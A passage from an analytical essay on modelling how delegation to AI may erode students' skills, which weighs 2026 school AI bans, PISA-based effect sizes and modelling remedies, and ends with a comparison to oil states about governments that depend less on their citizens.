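If a filter's model included only the explanation in the first row, the filter would raise its estimate of the coupling strength at each new low. As with the solar panels, a steady trend is not enough to tell whether feedback or an outside driver is responsible.

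### What school bans could reveal

In September 2026, the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*). These decisions change delegation from outside the model, as a test of the first equation requires.

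New York offers the better comparison because its high schools are exempt. Researchers could check whether unassisted test scores in the grades under the ban improve relative to earlier years, and whether the exempt grades show the same change. In Los Angeles they would have to compare against other districts, which may differ in many ways. Students in both cities can still use AI at home, so researchers would also need to measure how much delegation fell.

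The effect may be too small to detect. At the rates from the PISA fit, cutting D from 0.9 to zero for a year would raise scores by about 4 points, or 0.04 standard deviations. If students carried on at home and D fell by only 0.3, the gain would be little more than 1 point. New York has enough students to measure differences this small precisely, but a new textbook or a change in attendance could easily have a larger effect. An effect as large as the one Liu and colleagues found would be about nine times the 4-point gain and much easier to detect.

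A ban tests only half the loop, the effect of delegation on skill. The effect of skill on delegation might become visible when the ban ends. If the second equation is right, students with weaker skills should return to AI faster than stronger students with the same access and habits. A more direct test would be to give some students extra teaching without AI and check whether they later delegate less.

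The bans are also relevant to Jedlička's objection. If districts restrict AI because they fear that students are losing skills, falling capability reduces delegation, which is the opposite of its effect in Park and colleagues' equation. The estimate of γ could therefore be negative when the model is fitted to data from these districts. A better model would have separate terms for the individual's temptation to delegate and the community's decision to intervene.

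### Remedies without a comparable past

A discrepancy term could correct the first equation within the range of the PISA data. But no country in those data has lost most of its mathematical skill to AI, and a Gaussian process would return to its prior long before reaching such a state. Expert knowledge could constrain the term there, as it did for the simple machine. Here, though, the experts disagree about the term's sign, because Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken while Jedlička expects conflict to intensify.

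Filters that tolerate model error adapt only after their forecasts fail. The predictively oriented filter needed five readings to catch up in the cold-store example, and five more rounds of PISA will take until 2045. Annual tests would shorten the delay, but adding process noise would still not show whether lost skill has begun to increase delegation. If the loss is hard to reverse, adapting after the collapse will be too late to be useful.

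A multi-model ensemble could include versions with a loop, without one, and with organised resistance, but the data would give no basis for ranking them if they forecast past observations equally well. Combining the published models would be worse, because Park, Wu and Sahoo all assume that reliance on AI weakens human abilities. Their models would agree on the direction of the effect even if it were wrong.

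Trials and bans can measure individual links, but only in a society where employers still pay for human skills. That pay gives students a reason to learn even when AI could do their homework. If most jobs disappeared, students might lose that reason, and an estimate of α from today's schools would no longer apply. This is the Lucas critique again, and it corresponds to the fourth link in the hypothesis, in which people stop investing in skills because they expect automation.

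The remaining option is to borrow evidence from a partly similar regime. Irwin and colleagues compare governments that would live on AI revenue with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which depend less on taxing their citizens' work. They say most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Still, a careful comparison of oil states could give a modeller a rough prior for how governments behave when they need less of their people's money. It would provide little evidence about governments that no longer need people as soldiers, police or officials, because oil has never replaced people in those roles.
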